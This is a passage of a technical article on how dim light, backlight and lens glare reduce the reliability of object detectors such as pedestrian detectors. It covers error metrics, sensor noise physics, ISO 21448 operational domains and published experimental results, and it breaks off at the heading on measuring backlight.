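# Known Unknowns in Machine Vision: Finding Where Dim Light and Backlight Make a Detector Unreliable

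## Known unknowns, detectors and their operating conditions

An object detector is a trained model that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class label, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Cars, warehouse robots and security cameras use detectors to find people. Suppose a company has trained a pedestrian detector mostly on photographs from clear days, and a car using it is still on the road at dusk. The company knows that dusk makes detection harder, because the image gets darker and grainier and a person in a dark coat starts to blend into the hedge behind. But nobody there knows at what light level the detector will begin to miss people. It might happen at sunset, half an hour later, or only on a street without lamps.

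A low sun behind the pedestrian raises the same difficulty. Engineers can anticipate the glare without knowing how much of it makes the detector unreliable.

A condition like this is a known unknown. Its harmful threshold is the intensity at which it stops the detector from doing its task well enough. Finding this threshold requires defining "well enough" numerically and specifying who knows what.

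### What is known and what is unknown

Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, made the phrase "known unknowns" famous at a news briefing in February 2002, using it to mean things we know we do not know. fortiss (2022), a research institute in Munich, quoted the passage at the front of a white paper on safe AI. *MoDALAS* (Langford, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the phrase a narrower engineering sense, defining known unknowns as "conditions that can be described in appearance but have an uncertain impact" on a learning-enabled component, a part whose behaviour comes from training data. (A learning-enabled system is any system with such a part.) In the paper's example, a programmer can describe and simulate fog but cannot tell in advance how the detector will respond to any given bank of it.

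Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, had already written the idea as a formula:

x′ = T(g, x)

Here x is an ordinary camera image without the condition, g is a set of numbers that describes one instance of the condition, and T is a procedure that adds that instance to x to give x′. For a raindrop on the lens, g holds the drop's position, radius and blur. For dusk, g could be as simple as the share of daylight left. The condition is a "known unknown" because someone can write T and choose values for g, but can only learn what the detector returns on x′ by running it. On one street image, Langford's detector found a car and a cyclist. It still found both under light simulated rain but missed the cyclist under heavier rain, so there was a threshold between those two values of g, at least for that image.

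Nobody can write T for an unknown unknown, because nobody has thought of the condition. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) repeats an old example from AI research, in which a long list of the conditions for a car engine to start, such as fuel and a charged battery, still omits "There is no potato in the tail pipe." Once somebody has mentioned the potato, anyone can test for it. Whether a condition is a known or an unknown unknown therefore depends on the imagination and diligence of the people making the list. Langford names lens flare from a setting sun as a case that training and validation images frequently lack. Lens flare is a familiar event, so a team that leaves it out has overlooked a known unknown, which is harder to excuse than missing an unknown one.

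Other fields use these terms differently, which can mislead a reader who moves between them. Dietterich, writing about decision-making under uncertainty, defines known unknowns as the uncertain aspects of the world about which the computer can reason explicitly. The usual method is to name the uncertain variables, define a probability distribution over them, and update it on what the system observes. The knowledge is therefore in the system's model, whereas in Langford's usage it is the developer's. A detector with no variable for light level cannot reason about dusk, so under Dietterich's definition dusk would count as an unknown unknown for it, however well its developers can describe it. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring deep learning performance*, adopt Dietterich's terms and apply "known unknown" to the randomness of training, which causes two runs of the same recipe to yield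 models of different quality.

Open-set recognition involves classifying objects of familiar classes and rejecting objects of classes that were absent from training. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, use "known unknown classes" for labelled negative examples, such as pictures of hedges and lamp posts that the developer has marked as background. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies the term to inputs that a model cannot predict confidently, and keeps "unknown unknowns" for unseen inputs on which predictions are generally overconfident and false. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) likewise bases the distinction on whether the model is aware of its own lack of knowledge. By that criterion, a dark image on which the detector makes a confident mistake is an unknown unknown, even if people can see that the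 image is dark.

Langford's sense is the useful one for testing a detector because it picks out the conditions that a tester can produce on purpose.

### Counting a detector's errors

A tester needs images in which people have already drawn a box around every real object. The tester then decides which of the detector's boxes are correct, usually by measuring each one's overlap with a true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the two share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. This counts as a match if the minimum overlap is 0.5, a common choice, but as both a miss and a false alarm if the minimum is 0.75. Each real object can match only one box, so a second box around the same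 person also counts as a false alarm.

Three numbers sum up the result. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays low if either of them is low. Here is an invented example with ten pedestrians, photographed once at noon and once at dusk:

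| | Boxes returned | Right | False | People missed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Dusk | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.625 |

If the task requires an F1 of at least 0.65, the detector passes at noon and fails at dusk, even though its precision is higher at dusk. Someone who judged the results only by the boxes on the screen would find the dusk images slightly better than the noon ones, because the five missed people have no boxes.

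All three numbers also depend on the score cut-off, the confidence score below which the developer discards boxes. A lower cut-off usually finds more people and lets in more false boxes. An F1 quoted without its cut-off and its minimum overlap is therefore hard to compare with anything. (Falling confidence scores may look like a natural warning that the light has become too poor, but they are an unreliable one.)

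Detectors with similar F1 scores can also miss quite different shares of objects. Langford trained detectors of the same design on two collections of street images, KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, and reported F-scores of 82% and 80%. The KITTI detector had a recall of 88% and a precision of 77%, while the Waymo detector had a recall of 74% and a precision of 88%. The Waymo detector therefore missed about a quarter of the objects, and the KITTI detector about an eighth. That is a large difference for a car driving among pedestrians, and the requirements for such a car should probably set a minimum for recall as well as for F1.

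### The same people in a different light

Langford measured those figures on validation images from the same collections as the training images, so the figures describe how a detector performs on images like those it was trained on. The training distribution is the pattern of what the training images contain and how often, including how bright they are, how many people they show and what the people wear. An image unlike that pattern is called out-of-distribution.

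Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two ways that data can differ from the training data: covariate shift and semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the relation p(y|x) between an input x and its correct label y stays the same. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a semantic shift, the labels change because a new class appears or the definition of an old one changes. A person on an electric scooter would be an example for a detector whose developers did not know about electric scooters.

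This has two practical consequences for studying lighting. First, labels stay correct when the light changes. A pedestrian at dusk is still a pedestrian in the same place, so a tester can darken a labelled daylight image and keep the boxes that people drew on it. Second, light fades by degrees, unlike the arrival of the scooter, so a tester can ask how much dimming a detector can take.

The formula for covariate shift assumes that the image still determines the label. In near darkness that stops being true, because the same almost black rectangle may or may not have a person in it. Similarly, Langford and colleagues point out that a detector trained on extra images of dust clouds still cannot find an obstacle that a cloud hides completely. More data may fix a detector that fails at dusk because its training lacked dark images, but it will not help if the camera no longer records the person.

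Plenty of dusk images will be out-of-distribution, or unlike the training set, and still cause the detector no trouble. Conversely, Hodge and colleagues allow for gaps inside the region that a model has supposedly learned, where it errs because of its structure or the way its developers trained it. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems*, a study of sensor readings over time, goes further and defines unknown unknowns as situations absent from development and testing that show no shift in distribution. Measuring how unusual an image is therefore cannot replace measuring how well the detector performs on it.

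### The operational design domain and ISO 21448

Manufacturers of automated vehicles declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is fit to operate. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* lists road type, geographic area, traffic, weather, and time of day ("day" or "night") as typical entries. Dusk does not clearly fit either time of day, which is one reason to measure the light level.

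Czarnecki also shows how a requirement can refer to the domain. In the sample requirement, the system must, within the domain's conditions, detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 metres, with a delay of at most 0.5 seconds, a position error of at most half a metre, and a probability of at most one in a billion of missing someone. A recall of 88%, by contrast, means missing about one object in eight. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because recall on a street dataset includes small and distant objects in single images, while a car gets several images, and often several kinds of sensor, before it has to brake. But at dusk the extra images help less than one might hope, since the same poor light affects all of them.

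The road-vehicle standard for this sort of failure is ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022). It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is insufficient. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware. In the dusk case, the camera and computer work and the software runs as written, but the car still fails to register the person in the dark coat. The first edition, from June 2022, is still the published one. ISO is preparing a second edition, which was a working draft in July 2026, according to ISO's project page, *Véhicules routiers*.

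The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the overall aim as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that developers evaluate the known ones mainly by verification, which means checking the system against scenarios already identified as potentially hazardous. For the unknown ones, developers have to show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, and they must keep monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

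Dusk is hard to place in this grid. It is a known scenario in the sense that anyone can describe it, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) includes lighting among the factors that such scenarios cover. But nobody has established whether dusk is hazardous for this particular detector. A known unknown is a named region of the operational design domain that has not yet been classified as hazardous or not.

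Measuring the threshold shows whether the detector is safe in most of that region. Suppose the company has declared its car fit for every light level from full daylight, above 10,000 lux, down to 10 lux, roughly a lit street at night. Lux is the unit for the light that falls on a surface. The company tests the detector at a series of levels and finds that F1 is at least 0.65 at every level from 100 lux upwards and below 0.65 at every level from 40 lux downwards. Before the test, the whole range below daylight was uncertain. Now, for this requirement, the part above 100 lux is known safe, the part below 40 lux is known unsafe, and only the band between them is still uncertain. The company can test more levels inside that band, and it can also withdraw the car from everything below 100 lux immediately.

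In that example, an F1 of 0.65 makes a scenario safe only if someone has shown that the vehicle can do its task with a detector of that quality. F1 doesn't distinguish between missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead and missing one far off on the pavement, though the first is more dangerous. Calling the scenario safe also assumes that the detector performs similarly between two tested levels and at them.

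*When and How Severely* (2026) carried out this kind of conversion for a different component, the driving planner, which decides the path of the car. The condition was noise in the sensor data. For each of six driving scenarios, the study measured the noise level that the planner could tolerate, gave it a 95% confidence interval, and proposed entering the result in the operational design domain under ISO 21448. A single limit for all six scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them. The study also supports recording how severe the failures are, since two disturbances with the same average error can carry different risks. Noise in a planner's input differs considerably from dusk in front of a detector, but the finding about single limits probably applies to detectors too. A light level that is too low for finding pedestrians on a crowded crossing may be adequate on an empty road.

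A domain may have dozens of conditions, so testers have to choose which to measure first. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) suggests a profile for each of 21 driving behaviours that records which parameters of the domain stress that behaviour most. Such a profile can direct a tester to lighting, but it does not give the lux level at which a detector becomes unreliable, which has to come from tests on the detector in use. A retrained version needs its own measurement, even if the training procedure has not changed. Coakley and Gundersen ran each of 186 experiments 100 times with different random seeds and got a spread of results. They worked with image classifiers and forecasting models, but detectors train by the same kind of random process, so there is little reason to expect the threshold to stay the same.

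## How dim light degrades a detector

### From lux to electrons

A camera sensor measures light by counting it. Photons that strike a pixel during the exposure knock electrons loose in the silicon, and the camera converts the number of electrons into a brightness value. At dusk there are fewer electrons to count. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) gives an upper limit on the number of photons that reach one pixel, which amounts to:

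N = k × E × t × p² / F²

Here E is the light on the scene in lux, t is the exposure time, p is the width of the pixel, and F is the f-number of the lens (its focal length divided by the width of its opening). For a green pixel pointed at a mid-grey surface under household lighting, k is about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ per lux per second per square metre.

Suppose the camera in the company's car has pixels 3 micrometres wide, an f-number of 1.8 and an exposure time of 10 milliseconds. A mid-grey surface, which reflects 18% of the light, then gives each green pixel at most 4.6 photons per lux. The pedestrian's dark coat might reflect only 4%, or about one photon per lux at each green pixel. A green pixel imaging the coat therefore gets about 1,000 photons on an overcast day at 1,000 lux, 100 at 100 lux, and 10 on the lit street at 10 lux, where the company's declared range ends.

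Photons arrive at random. If the camera photographed the same coat many times, the counts would scatter around their mean N with a standard deviation of √N. This is photon noise, or shot noise. It comes from the physics of light and not from the design of the sensor, as *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) points out, so a better sensor cannot remove it. The circuit that reads out the pixel adds read noise, with a standard deviation of r electrons. The squares of independent noises add up, which gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

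SNR = N / √(N + r²)

Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions*, derive the squared form of this ratio, with a further term for electrons that heat sets free, which is negligible in short exposures. If every photon on the coat yields an electron and r is 5, the ratio falls like this:

| Light | Electrons N | SNR with photon noise only | SNR with r = 5 |
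|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lux | 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.2 |
| 100 lux | 100 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 10 lux | 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

Read noise hardly affects the signal-to-noise ratio on the overcast day, but on the lit street it cuts the remaining ratio by almost half. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* gives a rule of thumb that an image becomes acceptable at a ratio of 10 and excellent at 40.

Suppose a hedge behind the coat reflects 50% more light than the coat does. At 1,000 lux, a hedge pixel collects 1,500 electrons and a coat pixel 1,000, with noise below 40 in each, so the coat's outline is clear. At 10 lux, the counts are 15 and 10, with noise of about 6 in each. The difference is smaller than the noise, so no single pixel is enough to distinguish coat from hedge. Colour is lost even sooner, because under household lighting a blue pixel gets only about 38% as many photons as a green one.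 At 10 lux, a blue pixel on the coat gets about 4 photons, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7.

### Exposure and gain

A camera can make up for dim light by exposing for longer or by amplifying the signal. A longer exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio by collecting more photons, but it blurs anything that moves. Goyal and colleagues call noise and blur "dual corruptions" because changing the exposure to reduce one increases the other.

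In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a test car whose camera has 2,448 pixels across a 41-degree view, or one pixel per arcminute. The image of a pedestrian crossing ten metres ahead at 1.5 metres per second moves about 5 pixels during a 10-millisecond exposure and 26 during a 50-millisecond one. The researchers limited blur by driving at about nine miles per hour, and at night they cut the frame rate from 10 to 6 images per second to allow longer exposures. A car in ordinary traffic can't drive that slowly, so its night images will probably be worse.

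The other remedy is gain, which multiplies the signal after the pixel has collected it. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) warns that gain also multiplies the noise and so leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, which is true for photon noise and for read noise that arises before the amplifier. But *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (2025) shows that read noise that arises after the amplifier shrinks relative to the signal as the gain rises. Gain therefore helps somewhat in very dim scenes.

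Gain also has an upper limit. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) simulated a camera being driven out of a dimly lit construction tunnel, and the camera's gain was at its 40-fold limit for most of the run. Once gain is at its limit and the exposure is as long as motion allows, any further loss of light makes the image darker.

How dark an image gets at a given lux level depends on the camera, so the lux level at which dim light becomes harmful depends on the camera and its settings as well as the detector. In the robot set-up of *E-VLA* (2026), most pixels had values below 20 on a 0–255 scale when the light was under 75 lux, and people could barely make out the objects in the images. By contrast, *PaniCar* (2025) filmed a car every 15 minutes from daylight into darkness, with a lux meter beside it, and four pretrained detectors kept high confidence scores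 on the car throughout, provided its emergency lights were off.

### Where the detector loses the object

The first layers of a detector compute weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, which are large at edges and textures. If every pixel value drops to a tenth, these sums do too, but the constants that the network learned from bright images stay the same. Noise also produces sums that look like edges where there are none. Later layers combine these sums into features of whole objects, so a person in a dark image tends to produce weaker and less regular features.

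*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) identifies the step at which two detectors lose the objects they miss. Faster R-CNN first proposes about 1,000 regions that might contain an object, then classifies them. RetinaNet skips the proposals and classifies a dense grid of boxes, more than 160,000 for a small image. Both detectors adjust the position of each box and score the box for every class. They discard boxes below the score cut-off, and where several boxes with the same label overlap heavily, they keep the one with the highest score.

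For each missed object, Miller and colleagues checked the intermediate boxes, using a minimum overlap of 0.5 and a score cut-off of 0.3. They ran the check on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and on ExDark, which has 7,363 low-light photographs from the internet. These are the shares of missed objects for Faster R-CNN:

| Route | What went wrong | COCO | ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|
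| Never proposed | No proposed region overlapped the object enough | 20.0% | 7.1% |
| Badly localised | The adjustment moved a good box off the object | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Misclassified | A well-placed box scored only for a wrong class | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Taken for background | No class reached the cut-off in any well-placed box | 58.2% | 54.0% |
| Suppressed | A badly placed box with a higher score displaced the right one | 7.1% | 13.6% |

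Surprisingly, Faster R-CNN missed about the same share of objects in COCO (28.8%) and ExDark (28.4%). This is probably partly because people chose to take and post the ExDark photographs, so the objects in them are usually recognisable. ExDark also has 12 classes, compared with 80 in COCO.

A third collection came from robots exploring underground in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a search competition. In this collection, objects taken for background made up 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. But these detectors were trained to find different objects, such as ropes and helmets, so neither comparison isolates the effect of light.

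The most plausible main reason a detector misses objects in dim light is still that it mistakes them for background. Weaker features lower the score for "person", and once the score falls below the cut-off, the detector discards the box, even if it was in the right place. ExDark suggests that misclassification and suppression also increase when an object is partly recognizable. A developer can find out which failure is most common in a particular detector by running the same check on one set of scenes at several light levels. The check would need changes for transformer-based detectors such as DETR, which do not follow these steps.

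### The "Worsening Perception" experiment

Most of the measurements below use mean average precision, or mAP. To compute it, a tester lowers the score cut-off step by step, plots precision against recall for each class, and averages the areas under these curves. mAP50 uses a minimum overlap of 0.5. The stricter COCO variant averages over ten minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, so its values are lower.

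In *Worsening Perception*, an early study of this decline from autonomous racing, Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021) filmed traffic cones on a test track as the light faded on a winter's day. They ran the images through YOLOv3-tiny, a small, fast detector trained on daylight images. Its mAP was 0.793 in good light, 0.639 in the late afternoon, 0.273 at sunset, 0.043 at dusk and 0.010 at night. The late-afternoon and night images were taken only 20 minutes apart.

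Fursa and colleagues then tried to reproduce this fall artificially. They darkened every pixel of an image by the same proportion, set by a parameter from 0 to 1. They did this to the real good-light images and to images from a simulated copy of the track, and looked for the settings that gave the same mAP as real sunset or real dusk. On the simulated images, a setting of 0.78, which leaves 22% of the brightness, lowered mAP from 0.715 to the sunset value of 0.273. At any setting, the simulated images scored about 7 percentage points below the real ones.

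They described the decline as approximately exponential and the detector as effectively unusable at the two highest severities, dusk and night. However, the severities are times of day without lux readings, so the shape of the decline against actual light is uncertain. People could often still see cones that the detector had missed, so the camera had recorded enough in those images and the failure came from the detector. Preliminary training with dark images seemed to help, but not enough to make the night images usable.

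### Newer detectors at night

Later detectors are larger and better trained, but they still lose much of their accuracy at night if trained only on daytime images. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, which contains real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. mAP50 fell by 50% to 63% at night but by at most 3% in fog, so the change of dataset can't explain much of the loss at night.

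YOLO11m was the best of the five detectors. Between clear day and night, its precision on people barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.74, but its recall fell from 0.55 to 0.36. The pattern is similar to the invented example of ten pedestrians at noon and dusk.

The headline figure needs some care, because the average gives equal weight to four classes, and the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. The losses by class were:

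| Class | Fall in mAP50 at night, across five detectors |
|---|---|
| Car | 22–34% |
| Person | 35–49% |
| Bus | 77–88% |
| Truck | 73–91% |

The gap between cars and people is fairly reliable because it is based on hundreds of objects. Buses also lost 51–68% in rain, which suggests that part of their loss has little to do with darkness.

Training on night images recovers some of the loss, but how much varies between studies. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026), a detector trained on BDD100K's daytime images had an mAP50 of 0.526 by day and 0.354 at night. Adding night images to the training set raised the night score to 0.411, recovering about a third of the loss. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) reports a smaller gap on the EuroCity Persons collection.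 The miss rate of the pedestrian detector Pedestron rose from 14% by day to 20% at night, and fine-tuning on real night images brought it back to 14%. A YOLO detector's miss rate rose from 15% to 19%, and fine-tuning lowered it to 16%. For pedestrians in that collection, most of the night-time loss therefore came from a lack of night images in training, not from information missing in the night images themselves.

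More daytime training can even make things worse. Wang and colleagues drove the same routes on a closed test field by day and by night and matched the images to within centimetres. A YOLOv11 model pretrained on COCO had an average precision of 0.316 on cars at night. After fine-tuning on daytime images from the same field, it managed only 0.166. When a second network brightened the night images first, the fine-tuned detector reached 0.550, so the dark images must have held enough information to find many of the missing cars. (The brightening network had trained on other images from the same drives, which probably flattered the result.)

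Large pretrained models might seem likely to cope better. Open-vocabulary detectors, which search for whatever object a user names in words, have learned from huge collections of images and text. Wu (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image*, gave six of them edited COCO images. The strongest darkening, which turns a mid-grey pixel value of 128 into about 46, cost them little, but noise and blur were much more harmful:

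| Detector | Original mAP | Darkest | Noisiest | Most blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2-L/14 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | 31.3 | 28.5 | 18.1 | 15.1 |
| Detic | 22.8 | 20.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 |

These are mAP values in per cent. The darkened images had no extra noise, as if someone had taken a well-lit photo and turned down the brightness. Real dusk brings all three problems together, so the small losses in the "Darkest" column are not evidence that such a model is safe at night. According to *Detect in Any Scene* (2026), researchers have tested open-vocabulary detectors mainly on clean, static scenes. Low-light research often uses older detectors. For example, *AMIEOD* (2026), a method for brightening dark images, uses YOLOv3 from 2018 as its baseline.

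### Gradual or abrupt

Comparing a detector's performance by day and by night shows little about what happens at the light levels in between. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) tested those levels in *Making the Discrete Continuous*. They took 500 brightly lit people from a collection of unprocessed sensor images, calculated how many electrons each pixel had collected, and removed some at random, so that the darkened images had realistic photon noise. They did this twice, once with the gain fixed and once with the gain raised to compensate for the lost light. The detector was trained on unprocessed images that included dark scenes.

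| Mean electrons per pixel on the person | mAP, gain fixed | mAP, gain raised |
|---|---|---|
| 965 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

When the gain is raised, mAP falls by just under a third as the light falls by a factor of about 300. When the gain is fixed, the first tenfold loss of light lowers mAP by a fifth, but the decline then steepens, and the drop from 25 electrons to 11 removes more than half of the remaining score. Both columns start from the same thinned electron counts, so much of the fixed-gain loss must come from how the camera stored the signal and how the network responds to small pixel values.

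A detector required to reach an mAP of 0.25 falls short somewhere between 177 and 101 electrons with the gain fixed, and between 14 and 11 electrons with the gain raised. Raising the gain thus lowers the harmful threshold roughly tenfold.

A real camera would probably fall between the two columns. If its gain could rise 40-fold from the brightest row, it would reach its limit at about 24 electrons, and the image would darken below that. The thinned images also contain no added motion blur. Darkened images may not stand in for real darkness in general, but in a test on real low-light images, Pais and colleagues found nearly the same mAP for both, 0.30 for real and 0.31 for synthetic.

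The detector's performance mostly declines gradually with each halving of the light, but it falls steeply once the camera reaches its maximum gain. The decline can look abrupt over time because daylight fades so fast at dusk, as the racing team found over 20 minutes.

A detector's scores on ordinary test images may show no decline. On the real people in the same collection, Pais and colleagues got an mAP between 0.28 and 0.35 in every brightness group, including the darkest (3 to 34 electrons). Those photographs came from a camera with suitable settings, as the ExDark ones probably did.

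### Size and distance

Size made far more difference than light on those real images. The mAP was 0.11 for the smallest people, with boxes under about 14,500 pixels, and 0.57 or more for the largest. On ExDark, *EIVE* (2026) reports a similar spread for the detector Conditional-DETR: 0.078 for small objects, 0.264 for medium ones and 0.434 for large ones. Small objects are hard to detect in daylight too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of darkness.

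There is still good reason to expect darkness to affect small objects more. Averaging over n pixels improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high covers 4,000 pixels, so averaging can improve the ratio by a factor of up to 63. At four times the distance, the same person covers 250 pixels, and the maximum factor falls to 16. A network doesn't average this neatly, and a leg or a head covers far fewer pixels than the whole body, but a nearby person can remain detectable in noise that hides a distant one.

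Distance matters more under headlamps than under a uniform dusk sky. Under the dusk sky, a pedestrian twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels, each about as bright as before. When the car's headlamps supply the light, each of those pixels also receives only about a quarter as much, so the total light from the pedestrian falls to about a sixteenth.

The camera's own processing can add to the problem. In an example street scene from *ILLRAW* (2026), the image the camera had processed for viewing had better colours and sharper edges than the others, but detection on it missed most of the small objects, such as traffic lights. Most methods that used raw sensor data found the majority of them. People can also be hard to detect because they are small or partly hidden. Even after training on night images, the two detectors in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time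 Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* had miss rates of 11% and 13% for small pedestrians and 22% and 28% for partly hidden ones.

Darkness can even appear to improve detection if a test ignores distance. *ShadowWolf* (2025), a study of wildlife cameras, found that F1 for wolves was generally higher in 334 night images than in 806 daytime ones. The cameras' infrared lamps reach only about 15 metres, so the distant wolves that the detector missed by day did not appear in the night images. A fair comparison needs objects at the same distances in both sets, and it has to count people who are present but too dark to show up in the images.

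## How backlight and glare degrade a detector

When a low sun is behind a pedestrian, the street has far more light than it does at dusk, but most of that light comes from the background, and the side of the pedestrian facing the camera is in shade. According to *UBLLIE* (2026), a method for improving dim and backlit images, a dim image is usually dark all over, while a backlit one is badly exposed only in places. Brightening the whole image can make a dim one usable, but it turns the sky white in a backlit one.

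Glare is light from a strong source that strays onto pixels imaging other parts of the scene. A low sun usually causes both glare and backlight, but a person at the mouth of an underpass on an overcast day is backlit with little glare. A police car's flashing lamps at night cause glare with little backlight.

### Dynamic range and exposure

A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the strongest signal a pixel can record and the weakest one that stands out from the noise. Take a linear 12-bit sensor, which gives each pixel a whole number of counts from 0 to 4,095 in proportion to the light it collects. The exposure is such that the sky just reaches 4,095. If the pedestrian's dark coat is 1,000 times darker than the sky, each of its pixels gets 4,095 / 1,000, or about 4 counts. A hedge in the same shade that reflects 50% more light gets 6. A longer exposure lifts the coat but loses the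 bright parts of the scene:

| Exposure | Coat | Hedge in shade | Sunlit road | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky just reaches 4,095 | 4 | 6 | 410 | 4,095 |
| 10 times longer | 41 | 61 | 4,095 | clipped |
| 100 times longer | 410 | 614 | clipped | clipped |

A clipped pixel has reached its maximum value, so more light doesn't change it. With the longest exposure, everything more than ten times as bright as the coat becomes the same white, which would hide a cyclist in a pale jacket on the sunlit road.

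With the shortest exposure, the coat is a silhouette. A fold 10% brighter than the cloth around it differs by 0.4 counts, which mostly vanishes when the sensor rounds to whole numbers. If a full pixel holds 10,000 electrons, the coat's 4 counts correspond to about 10 electrons, as many as the same coat gave on the lit street at 10 lux. A pedestrian on a bright afternoon can therefore be as faint and noisy in the image as one at night.

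A detector may still find a silhouette, because the outline of an adult against a bright sky is very sharp. But usually only the head and shoulders are in front of the sky. The rest of the body is in front of something that is also in shade, such as a hedge or a parked car, so its outline is faint. In the street scene from *ILLRAW*, two detectors that read raw sensor data still missed several objects in the darker left part of the image.

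*High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a small YOLOv10 model on full-range images and on copies clipped at the bright end. F1 was 42.0% on the full-range images, 37.8% at the mildest of four saturation levels and 35.2% at the most severe, which are relative losses of 10% and 16%. The average loss is modest, perhaps because many objects lie outside the clipped regions. In one example, the detector found a person in the full-range image but not in the clipped one.

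Merging several exposures can widen a camera's dynamic range, but it can also introduce errors. *Depth-guided Multi-view Exposure Bracketing for HDR Robot Vision* (2026) compared three merging methods by running YOLOv8 on 90 hand-labelled real frames. Recall was 0.78, 0.81 and 0.83, and F1 was 0.63, 0.67 and 0.73. These figures imply a precision of roughly 0.53, 0.57 and 0.65, so the methods differed more in false detections than in missed objects. A plausible cause of the false detections is doubled edges where the exposures do not line up.

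Most cameras set their own exposure, often by bringing the average brightness of the image to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 18% of the range, the sky fills 30% of the frame, and everything else is as dark as the coat. The sky is then at about 60% of the range, near 2,450 counts, and the coat is at 2 or 3 counts. The bright background makes the pedestrian even darker than in the table, while the top 40% of the range goes unused.

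Automatic exposure also needs time to adapt. In the simulated tunnel exit from *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, it lagged with a time constant of half a second. As the bright exit filled the view, 35% of the pixels clipped, and the exposure recovered about 0.4 seconds later, once the camera was outside. The camera was moving at 4.25 metres per second, so it covered less than two metres in that time, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour would cover more than five.

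### Light scattered in the lens

Every lens scatters some of the light that enters it, off dust, scratches and the surfaces of the glass. When this stray light spreads over the whole image, it forms a haze known as veiling glare. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) compared images of identical scenes with and without veiling glare, and found that the images with glare had lower contrast throughout and shifted colours. The study used two unusually simple lenses, which probably scatter more light than the lens of a car camera.

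Even a little scattered light reduces the contrast of an object that registers only 4 counts. Suppose the sky fills half the frame at 4,095, and the lens spreads 0.5% of all the light evenly over the sensor. Every pixel then gains about 10 counts. The coat rises from 4 to 14 and the hedge from 6 to 16, so the hedge is now only 14% brighter than the coat, compared with 50% before. Software can subtract the 10 counts, but not the photon noise they add.

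Some stray light forms distinct shapes called lens flare, commonly streaks and rings. Light that reflects back and forth between glass surfaces can also form ghost images, which are faint, blurred copies of the source, often on the opposite side of the picture. *PaniCar* notes that flare typically appears when a bright source is in the frame or just outside it, and that microscopic scratches from everyday use are one cause. The level at which glare harms detection may therefore change as the camera ages, even if the software stays the same.

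In example images from *FlareX* (2025), flare caused a detector to miss bicycles and motorcycles, and in one case to label bicycles as motorcycles. Removing the flare with software corrected these errors, but a few selected images don't show how often such errors occur. *PaniCar* found that existing flare-removal methods improved the quality of pictures of emergency vehicles but did not significantly improve detection.

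Results from one camera are also hard to apply to another. In *Robust Glare Detection*, Esfahani (2021) collected glare images from several cameras and pointed out that glare looks different on each, depending on factors such as shutter speed and exposure.

### Measuring backlight

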